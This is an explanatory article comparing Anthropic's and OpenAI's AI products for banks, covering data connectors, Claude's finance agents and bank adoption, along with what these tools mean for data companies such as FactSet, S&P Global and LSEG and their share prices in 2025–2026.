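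### Anthropic's product compared with OpenAI's

The two companies differ most in how a bank pays for data. OpenAI includes some datasets in the product, while Anthropic has relied on connectors from the start. Its first partners included FactSet, S&P Global, Morningstar, PitchBook and Daloopa. In May 2026 it added eight more connectors, among them Third Bridge, which sells interviews with industry experts, and the data rooms of SS&C Intralinks. Anthropic's *Agents for financial services* lists these as available to "joint customers", meaning firms that pay both Anthropic and the provider. A bank without a PitchBook subscription therefore gets some PitchBook data from OpenAI, but would probably need a subscription to use PitchBook in Claude. A large bank that already has the relevant subscriptions gains less from OpenAI's approach, since both products connect to FactSet, S&P Global, LSEG and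 MSCI.

Anthropic has integrated Claude more deeply into Microsoft's programs than OpenAI has its own product. Claude works in Excel, PowerPoint, Word and Outlook, and an analyst who builds a model in Excel can turn it into slides without explaining it again. According to Anthropic, the slides then update automatically when the numbers change. If this works reliably, it would keep outdated valuations out of pitchbooks. OpenAI did not promise automatic updates at its launch, though its product can fill in a bank's own templates.

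On 5 May 2026, Anthropic also released ten agents for finance. Five are for research and client work. They draft pitchbooks, prepare meeting briefings, review company results, build financial models and follow market news. The other five check valuations, reconcile ledgers, close the monthly books, review financial statements and screen new customers for compliance staff.

Each agent combines written instructions, connectors and subagents, which are additional Claude models that handle parts of the job. An analyst might give the pitch agent a list of takeover targets. One subagent could choose comparable companies while another checks the method, and the analyst would receive an Excel model, a draft pitchbook and a cover note. The same agent can run overnight on Anthropic's platform, which logs every tool call and decision so compliance staff can inspect them. Anthropic expects firms to adapt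 the agents to their own conventions and says people approve the work before it reaches a client.

OpenAI named no comparable set of agents at launch. The practical difference may be small, because a banker can describe the same job to ChatGPT in a few sentences. Ready-made agents mainly save a bank from writing the instructions and give every analyst the same procedure. No published test appears to compare the two products on the same pitchbook, and neither company had a clear lead in tests of the underlying models.

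| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Launch of finance product | 10 September 2026 | 15 July 2025 |
| Data | Some datasets included, plus more than 50 connectors | Connectors to dozens of providers and company systems |
| Add-ins | Excel and Google Sheets | Excel, PowerPoint, Word and Outlook |
| Ready-made finance agents | None named at launch | Ten |
| Access | Eligible institutions with ChatGPT Enterprise | Agents on all paid Claude plans |
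| Training on business data | Not by default | Not by default |

*From OpenAI's and Anthropic's announcements.*

Anthropic's tools are easier to start using than OpenAI's. A small advisory firm can try the agents on an ordinary paid plan, whereas OpenAI must approve each institution first. Anthropic also sells the 2025 product through Amazon's cloud marketplace, so a bank can add it to an existing contract. "We want to reduce the deployment cycle from months to days," Nicholas Lin, who leads Anthropic's financial products, told Axios in *Anthropic deepens its ties to Wall Street* (2026). A large bank's own security and compliance reviews may well take longer.

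### What Anthropic's bank customers use Claude for

According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Eyes $40 Trillion Market as Revenue Surges Ahead of IPO* (2026), Anthropic said in the filing for its stock market listing that its customers include the ten largest banks in the Fortune 500, a ranking of US companies by revenue. This doesn't show how many people at each bank use Claude, or for what. A bank would count as a customer if its programmers used Claude but none of its dealmakers did.

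The known uses of Claude in finance are mostly outside investment banking. The British bank Barclays runs about 120,000 client emails a day through Claude, and BNY uses it in its operations, according to PYMNTS's *Barclays, Citadel and BNY Put Anthropic’s Claude to Work* (2026). Barclays also expects half of its developers to be using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, by the end of 2026, Business Quarter reported in *Barclays pushes Claude deeper into banking operations* (2026). Citigroup also chose Claude for its developers. The use closest to a junior banker's work is financial modelling at Citadel, a hedge fund.

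Anthropic can therefore show wider adoption than OpenAI can for its new product, but this compares Anthropic's whole business with banks to a single OpenAI product less than three months old. Banks can also use both, as Morgan Stanley does.

### Google, Microsoft, Bloomberg and the specialists

Google and Microsoft compete mainly through general office assistants that can draw on financial data. Google's Gemini Enterprise can use S&P Global's Adaptive Retrieval, and FactSet announced a partnership with Google Cloud on 30 June 2026. Microsoft has an advantage because bankers already work in its programs all day. Moody's customers can use Moody's data in Microsoft's Copilot.

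PYMNTS's *OpenAI and Anthropic Want the Junior Banker's 2 a.m. Shift* (2026) also names Rogo and Hebbia, start-ups that automate financial work, as well as Bloomberg and AlphaSense, which have their own content. Bloomberg has the most to protect because it owns both a large body of data and the terminal on which customers read it, so it has less reason than a smaller supplier to help bankers work in ChatGPT.

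FactSet's data is available in ChatGPT and Claude, but the company also sells FactSet AI for Banking, which it developed with the start-up Finster AI. FactSet describes this product as a system of agents that automates tasks for investment banking teams, using data from FactSet and other companies. It therefore competes directly with ChatGPT for Financial Services, for which OpenAI has optimised FactSet's connector.

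### How data companies could lose their customers

FactSet, S&P Global and LSEG sell both financial data and the software people use to search, chart and export it. Bankers who get their figures through ChatGPT still need the data but may stop using the software.

A hypothetical bank pays a data company $20,000 a year for each of 500 users, or $10 million. Once its bankers can ask ChatGPT for the figures, the bank pays for only 200 users, plus $3 million for a feed that ChatGPT can query. The data company's revenue from the bank falls to $7 million, even if the bank now uses ten times as much of its data. To keep that revenue at $10 million, the data company would have to charge $6 million for the feed. Hiring fewer junior bankers would reduce the number of users further.

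Losing daily contact with bankers could matter more to the data companies in the long run. A banker who opens a FactSet screen every morning knows where the numbers come from and would complain if the bank switched supplier, but someone who reads an answer in ChatGPT may barely glance at the name in the citation. OpenAI can learn which questions bankers ask and which data answers them best, and use this in negotiations with suppliers. Its bargaining position is strongest for figures from public filings, because several companies extract the same numbers and a capable model can read many of the filings itself.

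OpenAI has already taken over part of the data companies' relationship with banks, since a bank needs no separate contract with Daloopa or Crunchbase to use the built-in data. For existing subscriptions, the contract remains between the bank and the provider. OpenAI says that its partners bring "customer relationships" to the industry, along with expertise and trusted information. Those relationships may not last if customers rarely see a data company's own software.

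### Why licensed data could gain value

A model cannot deduce the price a bond traded at this morning or the rating Moody's will give a new one. Somebody has to collect or create that information. In The Information's *AI Tokenomics Come For Wall Street* (2026), the data companies argued that banks also need licensed, current data that they can verify and audit, and that an AI agent can consume far more data than any human analyst.

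A data company can also sell to every AI developer, so, as PYMNTS points out, it earns money whichever AI platform Wall Street chooses. In this account, OpenAI and Anthropic compete away each other's profits while both need the same ratings, prices and expert interviews. The argument is much stronger for Moody's, whose ratings nobody else can supply, than for a company that copies revenue figures from annual reports.

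Recent results give it some support. FactSet (2026) reported that the annual value of its subscriptions grew by 7.0% in the year to August, excluding acquisitions and currency effects, and credited "AI momentum" for part of the growth. *FactSet Q4 earnings beat masks GAAP profit slide* (Holloway, 2026) put adjusted earnings at $18.01 a share, above the $16.90 to $17.60 that FactSet had forecast a year earlier. However, profit under standard accounting rules fell because of restructuring costs, which the adjusted figure excludes.

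LSEG's data and analytics revenue grew by 5.2% in the third quarter of 2026, and LSEG's chief executive, David Schwimmer, said growth was accelerating across the subscription businesses. LSEG's *Q3 2026 Trading Update* (2026) also raised the company's forecasts for the year. Total income rose by 8.8%, but much of that growth came from a 12.5% rise in its markets business, which earns more when customers trade more.

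Customers' use of LSEG's data is growing much faster than the revenue. LSEG says that in the first half of the year, traffic on its real-time network rose 29% and automated requests for Tick History, its archive of past prices and trades, rose 48%. These figures aren't directly comparable with revenue, because busy markets also create traffic and Tick History is only one product. Still, they suggest that heavy use by AI agents won't increase a data supplier's revenue unless the contract charges for usage.

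Contracts of that kind are hard to write because an agent may repeat a query or try many datasets, so neither side can predict the bill. FactSet's chief executive, Sanoke Viswanathan, said customers value flexible pricing while they experiment. A Moody's executive said in June that customers pay for the tokens when they use Moody's data through ChatGPT, Claude or Copilot, whereas Moody's builds that cost into the contract when they use its own AI tools. A data company that sells its own assistant therefore keeps the customer but takes on an unpredictable computing bill. It avoids that bill when customers use its data through ChatGPT, though it may lose their attention.

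By July, The Information had found little evidence that AI had sped up or slowed the data companies' growth. But cancellations would appear late, because banks often sign subscriptions for several years. Revenue from other businesses can also hide weak data sales. S&P Global and Moody's, for example, have been rating more bonds because technology companies are borrowing to build data centres for AI.

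Meanwhile, LSEG is spending on businesses that a chatbot can't easily replace. It plans to buy the credit information provider Octus for $3.5 billion and the bond trading platform Trumid for about $1.75 billion.

### Share prices in February and May 2026

Investors have moved back and forth between these two views. In early February 2026, shares in software and financial data companies fell sharply after Anthropic and others promoted AI tools for finance and other professions. Investors already feared AI before then. A fund that tracks US software shares had lost nearly a quarter of its value since peaking in September, according to The Wall Street Journal's *AI Threatens a Wall Street Cash Cow*. Shares in Indian outsourcing companies fell too, so investors were selling many kinds of business that AI might disrupt.

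| Date | News | Share price reaction |
|---|---|---|
| 18 September 2025 | Weak forecast from FactSet | S&P Global −6.7%, Moody's −5.8% |
| 10 February 2026 | Weak forecast from S&P Global | S&P Global −9.7%, Moody's −6.8%, FactSet +0.8% |
| 24 February 2026 | Anthropic links FactSet's data to Claude | FactSet +7% |
| 5 May 2026 | Anthropic releases ten finance agents | FactSet down as much as 8.1%, Morningstar down more than 3% |

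*The moves on 24 February and 5 May are from during the trading day.*

S&P Global's weak forecast for 2026, as well as concern about AI, gave investors reason to sell when its shares fell on 10 February. The company forecast adjusted earnings of $19.40 to $19.65 a share, below the $19.94 analysts expected, Biswas and Kalita (2026) reported in *S&P Global shares fall on weak 2026 forecast, AI concerns*. The company also expected revenue growth to slow from 9% to between 6.6% and 8.6%.

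The forecast seems to explain that day's share price moves better than fear of chatbots does. Analysts at RBC pointed to slower growth in revenue from new ratings, and Moody's, the other big ratings company, fell with S&P Global. FactSet, which sells data and software but no credit ratings, ended the day slightly higher. Data was also the only S&P Global unit whose growth had sped up.

AI still played a part. The forecast's midpoint was only about 2% below analysts' expectations, but the shares fell almost 10%. They ended the day more than 23% down for the year, according to The Daily Upside's *S&P Global Shares Dragged by Market’s “Most Bearish Possible” AI Anxieties*, so they must have been down about 15% before the forecast. Analysts at JPMorgan thought the market was pricing in the worst possible outcome and had overshot.

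FactSet's shares moved in opposite directions after two similar announcements. They rose 7% when Anthropic linked FactSet's data to Claude, as StockStory reported in *Why FactSet (FDS) Stock Is Up Today* (2026). Ten weeks later they fell by as much as 8.1% after Anthropic released its finance agents, which also use FactSet's data, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Unveils AI Agents to Field Financial Services Tasks* (2026). In February investors apparently saw FactSet as a supplier to Claude, but by May they seemed to think Claude would hurt its business.

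Large moves in FactSet's shares are also fairly common. In the year to June 2026, they moved more than 5% on 21 days, or about one trading day in 12, according to Barchart's *Why Is FactSet (FDS) Stock Rocketing Higher Today*. The data companies' shares can also fall together without any news about AI products. Bose (2025) reported in *Wells Fargo Calls S&P Global, Moody’s Selloff ‘Unwarranted’ After FactSet’s Dour Forecast* that FactSet's weak forecast pulled down S&P Global and Moody's in September 2025, and that Wells Fargo's analysts called the reaction unwarranted because the businesses overlap so little.

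### What a one-day fall measures

A share price reflects the profits that investors expect over many years, so it can fall before a company loses any customers. In the earlier discounted cash flow example, if investors lower their forecast of long-term growth from 2% to 1.5%, the company's value falls from $1 billion to $923 million, a drop of almost 8%, even though next year's cash flow is the same.

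Investors could also keep their main forecast and add a new risk. A one-in-ten chance that AI will destroy 80% of a company's value reduces its share price by 8% today. The price can fall this way without any customer cancelling a subscription, and it should recover if the danger passes. To measure actual harm, an analyst would need to compare renewal rates, prices and user numbers at banks that adopted AI tools with those at banks that didn't.

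There appear to be no reports of a sharp fall in the data companies' shares on 10 September 2026, when OpenAI launched its product. Investors may have grown used to such launches. They may also have noticed that OpenAI was licensing data and connecting existing subscriptions rather than trying to replace them. A fall of 2% or 3% could have gone unreported because it would be within the usual range for FactSet's shares.

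By early October, FactSet's shares had fallen about 60% while its profit kept setting records, according to *FactSet: Es könnte interessant werden* (2026), a German article for investors. Most of that fall almost certainly came before OpenAI's launch, since the shares had already dropped sharply in September 2025 and again in May. If adjusted profit rose while the price fell by 60%, investors are paying less than half what they did for each dollar of that profit. They seem to doubt that the profit will last, though worries about restructuring costs, slower spending by banks and older competitors could all be part of the reason.
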